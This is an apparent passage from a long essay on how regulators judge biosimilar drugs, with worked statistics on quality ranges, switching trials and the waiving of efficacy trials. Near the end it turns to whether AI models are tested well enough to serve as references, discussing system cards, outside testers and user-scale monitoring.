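In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Bennett and colleagues (2004) reported 175 cases among patients on Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, against 11 for NeoRecormon and 5 for Epogen, two other versions of the hormone. The rate was 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin and 6 for Eprex with it. Nearly all the patients had injected the drug under the skin, which is more likely to provoke antibodies than injection into a vein. That may explain part of the difference between Eprex and Epogen, since American dialysis patients mostly received the drug into a vein.

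Researchers never settled the cause. One theory is that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the syringes' rubber stoppers that stimulated the immune system. Another is that the new formulation was less stable and let the protein clump. The company introduced coated stoppers, and regulators told doctors to give kidney patients the drug intravenously. Cases fell by more than 80 percent, but the two measures overlapped, so it's unclear which one worked.

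The active protein was supposed to be unchanged, and the laboratory comparison had not revealed a problem. A clinical trial would probably have missed it too. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial would need nearly 17,000 patient-years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Only close monitoring after the change could realistically have found the problem. Laboratories are now much better at detecting clumps and chemicals from packaging, but they still can't reliably predict an immune reaction.

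### Drift in marketed trastuzumab

A reference product can also change without anyone outside the company knowing. While developing a biosimilar of trastuzumab, scientists at Samsung Bioepis bought and tested batches of Roche's Herceptin with expiry dates from March 2014 to December 2019. Kim and colleagues (2017) reported in *mAbs* that the earlier batches were consistent, but properties related to immune-cell killing shifted markedly in batches expiring from about August 2018. More of the antibody molecules carried fucose, binding to the immune-cell receptor weakened, and the antibody killed fewer cancer cells in the laboratory.

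Roche could sell only batches that met its approved specifications, so the shift presumably fell within them. It is unclear whether the shift harmed patients. Pivot and colleagues (2019) followed up women from a trial that had compared Herceptin with Samsung Bioepis's competing biosimilar. Among the women on Herceptin, those who had received drifted batches seemed to do worse than those who hadn't. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned women to batches or planned this comparison when they designed the trial, and Samsung Bioepis funded the work.

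Herceptin isn't unusual. Schiestl and colleagues (2011), at Sandoz, had already found abrupt changes in marketed batches of rituximab and etanercept. Such findings are awkward for originators that insist a biosimilar must match their product almost exactly, since their own product may not match its earlier versions. Biosimilar makers also have to decide which version of the original to copy.

### Sampling and ranking

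A company starts assessing its biosimilar by buying batches of the reference product, preferably over several years. EMA recommends at least 10 batches and says 15 to 30 are often best. It also asks the company to keep sampling throughout development, in case the reference product changes over time. The company usually tests at least six batches of its own product, made from separate lots of the active protein, and should include every batch it has made at commercial scale.

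The company then lists the quality attributes and ranks them by how much each could affect potency, blood levels, safety or immune reactions. Potency and protein content rank high, while a missing lysine (an amino acid) at the end of an antibody's chain ranks low because enzymes in the blood commonly remove it. EMA wants the list, the ranking, the methods and the limits written into a plan. The plan should also say what the company will do if a critical attribute falls outside its limits. Otherwise a company could decide, after seeing its results, that the attributes it had failed to match were unimportant.

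### The quality range

For important attributes that a laboratory can express as a number, regulators usually accept a quality range:

mean ± *x* × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the reference batches. The choice of the multiplier *x* is a judgment, and EMA expects *x* to be smaller for more critical attributes. The biosimilar's batches should fall inside the range.

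Suppose the reference batches have an average potency of 100 and a standard deviation of 4. A biosimilar batch at 110 passes if *x* = 3, because the range is 88 to 112, but fails if *x* = 2, because the range narrows to 92 to 108.

A strict range can also reject a good product. If the biosimilar had exactly the same distribution as the reference, each batch would have about a 95 percent chance of falling within two standard deviations, and the chance that all six would do so is only 76 percent. With *x* = 3, the chance that all six pass rises to 98 percent, but the wider range also accepts products that differ from the reference. For example, a biosimilar with a true average of 106 and the same spread would have all six batches inside 88 to 112 about two times in three.

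FDA's 2017 draft guidance proposed a more demanding test for the most critical attributes, similar to the one used for a generic's AUC. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two averages had to lie within plus or minus 1.5 times the reference product's standard deviation. In the example that is 6 points, so the product averaging 106 would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018 after objections to, among other things, the number of batches the test would need. According to EMA, FDA's 2025 guidance uses the same general approach as Europe.

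Having less data makes it harder to pass a bioequivalence test but can make it easier to pass a quality range comparison. A company that tests three of its own batches has fewer chances of finding one outside the limits than a company that tests ten. This is why it matters that EMA sets an expected minimum number of batches and asks for all the commercial-scale ones.

The range also widens if the reference product varies more. At a standard deviation of 8 instead of 4, the limits at *x* = 3 are 76 to 124. The wider range is reasonable if patients have received batches across all of it without harm, but less so if the variation comes from drift. Suppose half the reference batches center on 100 and half on 80, each group with a standard deviation of 4. The combined mean is 90 and the combined standard deviation is about 10.8, so the limits are roughly 58 to 122. A batch at 60 would pass even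 though it is far below almost anything the original maker has sold. A reviewer shouldn't rely on the formula alone, because plotting the batches by date would show the two groups.

Small samples are another source of error. If 10 reference batches give a standard deviation of 4, the true value could plausibly be from 2.8 to 7.3. With 30 batches, the plausible range would be 3.2 to 5.4.

### Structure and function

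The company first confirms that its protein has the same amino acid sequence as the reference product. A different sequence rules out approval as a biosimilar, though traces of molecules with an occasional error are acceptable if the company identifies and controls them. The company then examines folding with several methods that rely on different physical principles, because even a small difference in folding can be serious and a single method may miss it.

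Functional tests measure what the protein does, such as how tightly it binds its target, how it binds the receptors that affect how long it stays in the body, and how strongly it acts on living cells. They also check folding indirectly, since a misfolded protein would probably bind poorly.

Small differences in attached sugars and electric charge are common, and the company has to find out what causes them. If its antibody has more positively charged molecules than the original, the company can separate those molecules and test them on their own. If it suspects that extra lysines are responsible, it can remove them with an enzyme and see whether the difference disappears.

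For an antibody that works by recruiting immune cells, EMA encourages companies to make samples with widely varying amounts of the sugar fucose and measure how well each one kills cells. The company thereby measures a small part of *f* in the earlier formula *y* = *f*(*m*), and can use the results to justify a limit on fucose. Without such evidence, the quality range depends on the weaker argument that any value found in the original must be safe.

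If a sensitive test finds a difference, a company normally can't dismiss it by running a less sensitive test that finds none. EMA also doesn't accept clinical data as justification for a substantial difference in an important attribute. The company should change its manufacturing process instead.

### Blood levels and immune reactions

The next step is a pharmacokinetic (PK) study in people. It resembles the bioequivalence study for a generic and normally uses the same limits, but companies often test the two products in separate groups because many antibodies stay in the body for weeks. EMA has seen several products fail to match because the company relied on the protein content stated on the original's label and discovered too late that the vials contained a different amount.

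Companies that sell in both Europe and the United States have often run a three-way study comparing the biosimilar, the American reference and the European reference. According to Goodwin Procter's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026), FDA proposed in March 2026 to drop this study when a company can justify using a foreign version of the reference. FDA estimates this could save about $20 million per product. The change would make it more important to establish that the foreign and American versions match, because companies might never compare the biosimilar directly with the American version in people.

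Blood samples from the PK study also show whether volunteers develop antibodies against the drug. These antibodies may make the drug leave the body faster, stop it from working or cause a reaction to the infusion. EMA says results from PK studies have generally agreed with those from larger trials. But if harmful antibodies appear late in treatment, a single dose may not be enough, and the study has to last longer.

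None of these steps can detect a problem as rare as the one with Eprex. The remaining uncertainty depends on how well scientists understand the protein and whether the company has explained every difference. Regulators traditionally asked for a comparative efficacy study to address that uncertainty, but Jones Day (2025) reports that FDA now proposes to make these studies the exception for therapeutic proteins.

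### Enoxaparin: a complex mixture approved as a generic

Whether a drug counts as "the same" as another or only "highly similar" depends partly on what laboratories can measure. Sanofi makes enoxaparin (Lovenox), which prevents blood clots, by breaking the long sugar chains of heparin into a mixture of shorter ones with different lengths and structures. No one can list every chain in a vial, and batches vary.

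FDA had approved Lovenox as a drug, not a biologic, so a copy could use the 1984 generic route if its maker showed that the active ingredient, enoxaparin, was the same. In 2003, Sanofi petitioned FDA to refuse generics unless their makers either matched Sanofi's manufacturing process or showed in clinical trials that their products were equally safe and effective. It argued that no one had fully characterized enoxaparin, so no one could show that a copy was the same.

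FDA decided that sameness did not require identifying every chain. It used five kinds of evidence:

- the physical and chemical properties of the mixture, such as the distribution of chain lengths;
- the source of the heparin and the type of chemical reaction that breaks it up;
- the building blocks of the chains and their arrangement;
- laboratory tests of how well the mixture slows clotting;
- its effect on clotting in healthy volunteers.

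Each kind of evidence limits how the two mixtures could differ. If they start from the same material, undergo the same kind of reaction and contain the same fragments in the same proportions, it's hard to see how they could differ in an important way that left clotting unchanged. FDA also compared impurities that might provoke an immune reaction. In July 2010 it approved the first generic, from Sandoz and Momenta, without a clinical trial of whether the drug prevented clots. Sanofi sued, but a federal court refused to block sales.

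European regulators classify enoxaparin as a biological medicine, so copies there are biosimilars. The first ones reached the market in 2016. The mixture is the same in Europe and the United States, so we can't judge how well anyone understands a product from its legal category alone. Better measurement allowed FDA to treat copies of enoxaparin as generics, although Sanofi had claimed the drug was too complex to copy without trials. This worked because scientists also knew how heparin affects clotting and could measure that effect directly.

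### Infliximab and extrapolation

An original biologic may be approved for half a dozen diseases, with separate trials supporting each approval. A biosimilar maker usually tests its product in one or two of those diseases. Regulators call it extrapolation when they also approve the biosimilar for the others.

When regulators approve a biosimilar for bowel disease after a trial in arthritis, they rely on evidence about the original drug. Trials have shown that the original works in both diseases, and the laboratory comparison shows that the biosimilar has the properties responsible for those effects. The arthritis trial adds a check that the match holds in patients. The weakness in this reasoning is that different properties may matter in different diseases, so a match in one disease doesn't guarantee a match in another.

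The first big dispute over this concerned infliximab, which Janssen sells in the United States as Remicade. It blocks TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation, and treats rheumatoid arthritis, ankylosing spondylitis (an arthritis of the spine), psoriasis, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The Korean company Celltrion tested its biosimilar, CT-P13, in 606 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. After 30 weeks, 60.9 percent of those on the biosimilar and 58.6 percent of those on Remicade had improved by at least a fifth on a standard scale. A second study found equivalent blood levels of the two drugs in 250 patients with ankylosing spondylitis. The European Union approved CT-P13 in September 2013 for all the diseases Remicade was approved to treat.

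Health Canada, by contrast, approved the biosimilar in January 2014 for arthritis and psoriasis but not for Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis. Fewer of the biosimilar's molecules lacked the sugar fucose, and it bound less strongly to the immune-cell receptor than the reference product did. That probably didn't matter in arthritis, where the drug mainly works by blocking free TNF. In the bowel, infliximab may also work by killing or disabling immune cells that carry TNF on their surface, and the difference in fucose could affect this.

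The objection was reasonable, because a drug that blocks TNF can work in rheumatoid arthritis and still fail in Crohn's disease, as etanercept did. European gastroenterologists also argued that biosimilars needed trials in bowel disease first.

Celltrion answered that the difference in cell killing appeared only in the most sensitive laboratory tests and disappeared under conditions closer to those in the body. European regulators accepted this, and Health Canada added the bowel diseases to the approved uses in June 2016 after further evidence. In a later randomized trial, reported by Ye and colleagues (2019) in the *Lancet*, 69.4 percent of 111 Crohn's patients on CT-P13 had responded after six weeks, against 74.3 percent of 109 on Remicade. The difference of −4.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −16.9 to 7.3, met the trial's limit of 20 points but does not rule out a moderate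 disadvantage for CT-P13. The laboratory evidence is still the stronger reason for thinking the two products work equally well in Crohn's disease.

### Switching patients

Switching to a biosimilar after years on the original raises a different question from starting on one. The immune system might tolerate each product but react to the change between them. Doctors with stable patients had good reason to worry about this, because a patient who develops antibodies may also stop benefiting from the original.

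Norway's government paid for NOR-SWITCH, a trial of switching patients from Remicade to its biosimilar CT-P13. Jørgensen and colleagues (2017) enrolled 482 patients who had one of six diseases, including Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and had been stable on Remicade for at least six months. Half stayed on Remicade and half switched to CT-P13, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug they were receiving. Over a year, disease worsened in 26 percent of those who stayed and 30 percent of those who switched. After adjustment, the difference was 4.4 percentage points in favor of staying, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.7 points in favor of staying to 3.9 points in favor of switching.

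The biosimilar passed because the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a disadvantage of up to 15 percentage points. That margin is generous when only about a quarter of patients were getting worse anyway. The trial was also too small to test each disease separately. Among patients with Crohn's disease, 36.5 percent of those who switched got worse, against 21.2 percent of those who stayed, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

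One of six subgroups can easily show a worse result by chance, and later evidence suggests that this one did. In a 26-week extension, patients who had stayed on Remicade also switched to the biosimilar. Disease worsened in 11.6 percent of them, compared with 16.8 percent of those who had been on the biosimilar all along. The difference in Crohn's disease did not recur.

Herndon and colleagues at the FDA (2023), in *PLOS ONE*, pooled 31 studies of 21 biosimilars, in which 5,252 patients switched between a biosimilar and its reference product. For deaths, serious side effects and stopping treatment, the difference in risk between patients who switched and those who did not rounded to 0.00, with 95 percent confidence intervals within one percentage point of zero. Rates of antibodies against the drugs were also similar in the two groups.

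This is strong evidence that switching doesn't commonly cause harm, but it can't exclude a rare harm. Even if none of 5,252 patients had a particular reaction, the true rate could be about 1 in 1,750, which is far higher than the yearly rate of red cell aplasia with Eprex. An average over 21 products could also hide a problem with one of them. The review also didn't cover switches from one biosimilar to another, which will become common as more biosimilars of the same reference product compete.

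Patients who never switch products still receive different versions over time, because the makers of reference products keep changing their manufacturing processes. Remicade had gone through more than 30 manufacturing changes by 2013. Regulators had checked each one, but any concern about a single switch to a well-matched biosimilar should in principle apply to some of those changes too.

### The American dispute over interchangeability

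In the United States, FDA can also designate a biosimilar as interchangeable if it is expected to produce the same clinical result as the reference product in any given patient. For a drug that patients take more than once, alternating between the two must also be no riskier than staying on the reference product. A pharmacist can then substitute the interchangeable biosimilar for the reference product without asking the prescriber, subject to state law. For other biosimilars, the prescriber generally has to specify the biosimilar on the prescription.

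FDA at first expected most applicants to run a switching study. In one such study, VOLTAIRE-X, researchers enrolled 238 people with psoriasis who were on the antibody Humira and switched half of them between Humira and a biosimilar three times. The two groups had equivalent blood levels of the drug afterwards. Switching studies add time and expense, and a biosimilar without one could look inferior even though every biosimilar must already be shown to have no clinically meaningful difference from the original.

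In June 2024 FDA proposed to stop expecting switching studies. Citeline's *Biosimilars* reports that the agency cited its growing experience and better laboratory methods. By October 2025 FDA had approved 76 biosimilars and said it generally no longer recommended these studies. *FAQ* (Schoenthaler, 2026) notes that the new recommendations were still in draft in late August 2026. The next month FDA published a draft strategy that followed its September 2025 workshop (FDA, 2025). *How Analytical Advances Reshape Biologic Patent Strategy* (Nellesen, 2026) reports that the draft strategy includes the view from the workshop that laboratory data are more likely than clinical data to reveal differences between products.

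Mondaq's *FDA Releases Congressional Justification For FY 2027 Budget* reports that FDA also wants Congress to abolish the separate standard and treat every approved biosimilar as interchangeable, because the two categories have confused doctors and patients. A bill to end the distinction passed a Senate committee on June 17, 2026, and a House committee in late July, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Action On FDA Bills Ahead Of August Recess* (2026). National Law Review's *New Biosimilar Legislation Addresses Inflation Reduction Act Delay Provision* still lists the change as a proposal. RAPS's *Manufacturers seek more alignment, consistency in FDA biosimilar, interchangable strategy document* reports that some manufacturers' groups want Congress to align the American definition with those of other regulators. European regulators declared in 2022 that approved biosimilars are interchangeable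 with their reference products, but left each country to decide whether pharmacists may substitute them.

Opponents object for different reasons. The Infusion Access Foundation, a patient group, told FDA that dropping the studies blurs the difference between the two categories and would encourage insurers to override doctors' choices, RAPS reports. BIO and PhRMA, trade groups that represent originators, opposed an earlier plan to remove statements about interchangeability from labels. BIO argued that health workers rarely consult FDA's online list and might assume that a product was interchangeable when it wasn't (RAPS, 2023). The Biosimilars Forum, an industry group, worries about the opposite mistake and asked FDA to state that approval without a switching study doesn't make a product less safe or effective, according to AIS Health's *Comments on FDA Interchangeability Draft Guidance Run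 the Gamut*.

BIO's argument would no longer apply if every biosimilar became interchangeable, since there would be no distinction to misunderstand. The scientific case for routine switching studies is also weak. A study of a few hundred people can't detect a rare immune reaction, and the pooled results make a common one unlikely. The concern about insurers is more serious, but it is about who should choose a patient's medicine, which can't be settled by a switching study. Patients may also have trouble with an unfamiliar injection device, and if a reaction occurs, doctors need to know which product the patient received. Congress could require pharmacists to notify prescribers and record the exact product without keeping two scientific standards.

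## When laboratory comparison can replace an efficacy trial

For most of the past two decades, the last and most expensive step in developing a biosimilar has usually been a comparative efficacy study, a clinical trial that tests whether the biosimilar and its reference product produce equivalent results in patients. Such a trial can be a poor way to find a difference between two nearly identical drugs. FDA calculates that these studies usually take one to three years, cost $24 million on average and add "little scientific value compared with advanced analytical testing", according to FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (2025). Since October 2025, regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada have all moved to stop asking for them routinely.

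### Why a trial can miss what a laboratory finds

A drug's effect usually levels off as the dose rises. Once the drug has blocked nearly all of its target, adding more makes little difference. A common formula for this is

effect = *C* / (EC50 + *C*)

*C* is the drug's concentration, and the effect is expressed as a fraction of the drug's maximum effect. EC50 is the concentration that produces half of that maximum.

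Suppose a dose keeps the drug's concentration at nine times EC50, which produces 90 percent of the maximum effect. If a poor biosimilar delivers 20 percent less drug, the concentration falls to 7.2 times EC50, but the effect falls only to 87.8 percent. If the concentration had started at EC50, the same shortfall would have lowered the effect from 50 percent to 44.4 percent.

This greatly affects trial size, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of patients needed. Suppose results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop from 50 to 44.4, a trial needs about 320 patients in each group, compared with about 2,040 for the drop from 90 to 87.8. A PK study avoids this problem because it measures exposure directly. If exposure varies by 30 percent between people, a study with about 28 people in each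 group has the same chance of detecting the 20 percent shortfall.

A biosimilar that binds its target too weakly raises the same difficulty. If its EC50 is 25 percent higher than the original's, the formula gives the same loss of effect as delivering 20 percent less drug. A laboratory can measure binding at many concentrations, including those where the effect changes quickly, and can repeat the test as often as necessary.

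Efficacy trials of biosimilars are designed to show that any difference lies within a margin, which may be 15 points or more, not to detect a difference of two points. In the example, a product that delivered only half the drug would still produce 82 percent of the maximum effect, 8 points below the original. It would probably pass a trial with 300 patients in each group and a margin of 15 points.

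The case for relying on laboratory comparison is weaker when the usual dose is on the steep part of the curve, where a trial can detect differences more easily. It is also weaker when a harmful effect has a much higher EC50 than the beneficial one. For instance, if a quarter too much drug raises the benefit from 90 to 91.8 percent of its maximum, it could raise a side effect from 10 to 12.2 percent of its own maximum, an increase of more than a fifth.

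A trial also measures results in patients directly, so it can reveal a difference even if nobody knows which property of the protein is responsible. A laboratory comparison requires scientists to know which properties to test, so the case for dropping the trial depends on how well they understand the protein.

### EMA's conditions for dropping the trial

EMA adopted its reflection paper on this subject on March 16, 2026. The paper's premise is that two proteins with the same structure will bind to the same receptors equally well and so have the same effects in patients.

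That is hard to dispute for identical proteins. But EMA extends the argument to proteins that are "highly similar", and a small difference in structure can sometimes matter, as fucose does for antibodies that recruit immune cells. To justify the extension, EMA sets five prerequisites:

- Scientists have comprehensive knowledge of how the molecule works.
- Laboratories can characterize its structure and the attributes that affect its function in detail, using methods that rely on different principles.
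- Functional assays, such as tests of potency and receptor binding, are available.
- The company has a validated manufacturing process, with controls that keep future batches consistent.
- The company has fixed its plan for the comparison in advance.

Knowing the mechanism tells the company which attributes to match. EMA admits that nobody can always work out a numerical relationship between an attribute and the results in patients. It asks instead for enough knowledge to rank the attributes by risk, which is less than knowing *f* in the earlier formula *y* = *f*(*m*), but more than a generic maker needs. (Knowledge of the mechanism is also the prerequisite that AI developers would find hardest to meet.)

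Functional assays then test whether similar structures behave similarly. An efficacy trial can test only the few early batches its patients receive, while the manufacturing requirement also covers the batches that later patients may receive years afterwards.

EMA also used to require companies that skipped an efficacy trial to measure an accepted short-term effect of the drug in the body, such as the rise in white blood cells caused by filgrastim. EMA now thinks such measurements add little if laboratories can characterize the protein's function well. This opens the shorter route to many antibodies without a convenient marker of this kind.

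How much knowledge counts as "comprehensive" is still a matter of judgment. In the infliximab dispute, European and Canadian regulators disagreed about whether a difference in immune-cell killing mattered in bowel disease. They could similarly disagree about whether a future drug's mechanism is clear enough to skip a trial. EMA's *Outcome of the Public Consultation* (2026) reports that commenters on the draft wanted explicit criteria or decision trees. EMA added examples and clarified the conditions, but reviewers still have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

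### Where EMA still wants a trial

EMA will not waive the trial if the available laboratory methods aren't sensitive enough or if nobody understands how the product works. It may also refuse if scientists only partly understand how it works and how its structure affects its function, because the company then can't tell which attributes are critical.

EMA says many cell-based products would fall into this group today. These products consist of living cells, such as immune cells that a laboratory has altered to attack a patient's leukemia. After infusion, the cells multiply, respond to their surroundings and may attack the cancer in several ways. Even if a company measured hundreds of the cells' properties very precisely and matched every one, a reviewer still wouldn't know whether they included the properties that make the treatment work.

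Some hormones and enzymes pose a milder version of the problem. They carry sugars at many sites, and if a biosimilar's pattern of sugars differs from the original's, EMA may require an efficacy trial before approving it.

A trial may also be necessary if the drug acts where it is applied and barely enters the blood, because a PK study then provides little information. Heparins are an exception. Laboratories can't measure their blood levels in the usual way but can measure how much the drug slows clotting, and EMA accepts a comparison of that effect, with limits set in advance.

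In all these cases, the trial is needed because laboratory tests can't detect enough. Even a successful trial doesn't justify ignoring a serious difference that those tests have found.

### FDA's drafts

FDA published its own draft on October 29, 2025, updating its 2015 guidance and keeping the main title, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*. In the 2015 guidance, FDA told companies to work in steps, starting with laboratory comparison and blood levels, and then to decide whether enough uncertainty remained to justify an efficacy trial. FDA could therefore already do without a trial in principle, but many companies still ran them, as it acknowledged in 2023.

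FDA's *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025) notice explains the change by experience. The agency has seen many differences between biosimilars and their reference products and learned how they affect patients, and it now considers laboratory comparison generally more sensitive than an efficacy trial. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025), the draft recommends that companies consider the shorter route when:

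- both products come from clonal cell lines, are highly purified and can be well characterized in the laboratory;
- scientists generally understand how the reference product's quality attributes relate to its efficacy, and the comparison includes tests of those attributes;
- a PK study in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

A company that meets these conditions would need the laboratory comparison, a PK study and an assessment of immune reactions. As in Europe, the main exception is drugs that act locally, such as those injected into the eye. Even for these, FDA is willing to discuss a trial that measures something other than efficacy.

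The draft is narrower in scope than EMA's paper, covering only therapeutic proteins, and less specific. Latham & Watkins note that it gives little idea of how FDA will decide when the laboratory evidence is good enough. A company could lose years if FDA asks for a trial late in the process, so in the draft FDA advises companies to discuss their plans with the agency before starting clinical studies.

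FDA didn't need a new law for this. The 2010 statute requires laboratory data, an assessment of toxicity and a clinical study, but it lets FDA waive any of these it considers unnecessary. A pharmacokinetic study can also count as the clinical study. For generics, Congress listed what FDA may require, and the agency can't add to that list.

FDA's draft on PK studies, published on March 9, 2026, would further reduce the clinical evidence required. If FDA adopted both drafts, a company could get approval after a single PK study comparing its biosimilar with a European version of the drug. The laboratory comparison would then have to support the conclusions that the biosimilar matches the European product and that the European product matches the American one.

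FDA announced at the same time that it was withdrawing the 2015 guidance. According to Goodwin Procter, FDA explained that the guidance dated from when the agency had approved only one biosimilar and no longer reflected its thinking. The agency plans to combine its advice in a new document, but it withdrew the old one first.

Neither draft appears to have become final by early December 2026. Martin Makary, FDA's commissioner, expected to finalize the October 2025 draft within three to six months, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars* (2025). FDA still listed it as a draft in March 2026. The biosimilar guidance FDA finalized in October 2026 covers manufacturing changes instead. FDA's guidance isn't binding even when final, so companies can already follow the draft, but they have less assurance that the advice won't change.

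Some companies seem to be developing biosimilars without new efficacy trials. *Regulatory Changes Boost Biosimilars Development* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, examined 202 biosimilar submissions and approvals from 2023 to 2026 in Canada, the United States and Europe. It found a growing number without new efficacy trials and credited new policies, including one that Canada introduced in May 2026. The policies probably explain less of the increase than the firm suggests. Developing a biosimilar takes years, so many of these companies must have decided to skip the trial before the policies changed. The firm also searched only one public trial register, so it would have missed trials registered elsewhere.

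### What past trials added

EMA also argues that, in its experience, efficacy trials generally haven't provided pivotal information. It cites reviews by Bielsky and colleagues (2020), Guillen and colleagues (2023) and Kirsch-Stefan and colleagues (2023), and a 2024 workshop of international regulators.

Samsung Bioepis's trastuzumab shows how a regulator can reasonably set a trial result aside. Pivot and colleagues (2018) gave the biosimilar or Herceptin to 875 women with early breast cancer before surgery. In the main analysis, 51.7 percent of women on the biosimilar and 42.0 percent on Herceptin had no remaining cancer in the breast at surgery. The adjusted difference was 10.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.1 to 17.3. The trial met its limits for the ratio of the two rates, but the interval for the difference extended past the 13 points the researchers had allowed.

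The European Union approved the biosimilar in November 2017 anyway. The most likely explanation for the trial's result was the drift in Herceptin, which affected some of the batches used. The trial may well have detected a real difference, but only laboratory testing could show which product had changed and why.

In 2006 EMA's scientific committee recommended against approving Alpheon, a copy of an interferon for hepatitis C. More patients relapsed after taking Alpheon than after taking the original, and patients on Alpheon had more side effects. But the committee had also found differences in impurities, too little evidence of stability and a poorly validated manufacturing process, problems that would have been enough to reject Alpheon without a trial.

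Companies usually abandon or rework a product that fails to match in the laboratory, so the trials in this record mostly tested products that had already matched. That helps explain why they found few bad ones. The record is still relevant, because regulators would waive the trial only for products that had also matched. The important number is therefore how many bad products pass the laboratory comparison.

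The trials are a weak guide to that number. If they are too insensitive to detect most differences, as regulators say, then finding none isn't strong evidence that the products were equivalent. The number of products is also small. Even if trials of 50 products had revealed no real problems, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Companies whose trials went badly may also have given up without applying, and would then be missing from regulators' files.

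Efficacy trials are less useful when few of the products that match in the laboratory work worse in patients. Suppose 1,000 biosimilars match their reference products in the laboratory, but 20 of them work noticeably worse in patients. If each is tested in a trial that catches 80 percent of bad products and wrongly fails 10 percent of good ones, 16 bad products and 98 good ones will fail. Most failures would be false alarms, and at $24 million a trial, catching each bad product would cost $1.5 billion. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, that cost would fall to $300 million, and nearly half the failures would be real.

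Dropping the trial may also change what companies submit. A company that expects to spend $24 million on a trial has a strong reason to make sure its product matches the original first. Without that expense, a company might submit a borderline product and hope that reviewers accept its explanations. EMA's requirements to fix the plan in advance and include all commercial-scale batches should help. Past trials can't show whether these safeguards are enough, because companies ran them under the old rules.

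### Immune reactions and rare harms

Dropping the efficacy trial matters most for detecting common or moderately common immune reactions. Suppose 5 percent of patients on the reference product develop antibodies against it, compared with 10 percent on the biosimilar. An efficacy trial with 300 patients per group has about a 65 percent chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 27 percent for a pharmacokinetic (PK) study with 100 people per group. The PK study may also give only one dose, so it could miss antibodies that appear after months of treatment.

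Speakers for the originators' trade groups raised these limits at an EMA meeting in September 2025. EMA's *Workshop on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2025) reports that participants pointed to the large safety record of approved biosimilars, which has revealed no specific concerns. They also agreed that a company could run additional studies if its product posed a particular risk. EMA strengthened its advice on immune reactions in the final paper. It also considers it better to reduce an impurity that the original lacks than to try to predict the immune response to it.

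The safety record is reassuring, but most of those biosimilars had also been through an efficacy trial, so the record can't directly show how safe biosimilars approved without one will be. A better argument for dropping the trials is that they seem to have kept very few products off the market, so much the same products would have been approved without them. Where harmful antibodies are common or develop late, the longer PK study that EMA asks for is a sensible replacement, and companies should take it seriously.

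Efficacy trials never offered much protection against rare harms. A trial with a few hundred patients could not have been expected to reveal a reaction as rare as the one with Eprex, so regulators have to rely on monitoring after approval. Participants at EMA's workshop nevertheless insisted that companies establish biosimilarity before approval, rather than use later monitoring to find out whether the match was good enough.

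### New kinds of protein and doctors' confidence

FDA received 23 comments on its October draft. According to Eglovitch's *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (2026), the originators' trade group PhRMA objected that regulators' experience comes from a limited set of proteins, such as well-characterized antibodies. PhRMA wanted FDA to keep recommending efficacy trials for newer products, including antibodies that bind several targets or carry a toxic drug into cancer cells.

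PhRMA has a point, although the originators it represents benefit when biosimilars cost more to develop. An antibody that carries a toxic drug can differ from the original in how many drug molecules it carries, where they attach and how easily they come off. Experience with ordinary antibodies is little help in judging how much each of these differences matters to patients. EMA's conditions would already require a company to explain them, so the disagreement is partly about who has to justify the decision on whether to run a trial. PhRMA would expect a trial for these products by default, while biosimilar makers want FDA to ask for one only if it would answer a specific question that the other evidence can't.

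The biosimilar makers' rule is better, provided it counts "Does this new kind of protein behave as laboratory tests predict?" as a specific question. It often should for the first few copies of a new class. Once several trials have confirmed the laboratory predictions, later companies would have a stronger case for a waiver.

Doctors may also trust a biosimilar less if no one has tested its efficacy in patients, and their doubts could produce a nocebo effect. RAPS's *FDA official urges sponsors to use alternatives to clinical efficacy studies* reports that Sarah Yim, who directs FDA's biosimilars office, wants to reduce reliance on efficacy trials and build public confidence in biosimilars. EMA's workshop recommended publishing the reasons for accepting a product without an efficacy trial, so that doctors could judge the evidence themselves.

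The issue will matter more if the United States also makes every biosimilar interchangeable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars* points out that pharmacists could then substitute some biosimilars based on laboratory comparison, blood levels and an assessment of immune reactions. Still, a trial that reveals little about the product is an expensive way to reassure people, and a company that thinks doctors need one can choose to run it.

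## Whether any AI model is known well enough to serve as a reference

Regulators can let a biosimilar maker skip an efficacy trial because the original drug has already been through trials. A developer that wanted to clear a new AI model by comparison would need an older model known roughly as well as that drug. No frontier model has gone through anything like FDA's review of a new drug, but developers, outside testers and users have learned a lot about some of them.

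### What the testing covers

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new frontier model, describing the tests it ran and their results. The card can run to more than 100 pages and typically covers how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, how easily users can get it to violate its safety rules, and whether it deceives people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 hacking exercises and has added harder ones since, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

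Developers write these cards about their own products, just as drug companies run their own trials, so self-reporting doesn't disqualify the cards by itself. But FDA's reviewers received Lilly's data on duloxetine, could reanalyze it, and could have refused approval, whereas an AI developer chooses the tests, decides which results are acceptable, and decides whether to release the model.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States, and private groups such as METR and Irregular, also test some models before release. They have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. But they depend on the developer for access, and they can't stop a release.

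### What hundreds of millions of users can reveal

Public use of AI models provides far more data than any drug has at launch. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If one user in a million encountered a problem each week, that would be about 800 people. A problem that rare would almost certainly not have appeared among Lilly's 2,418 patients.

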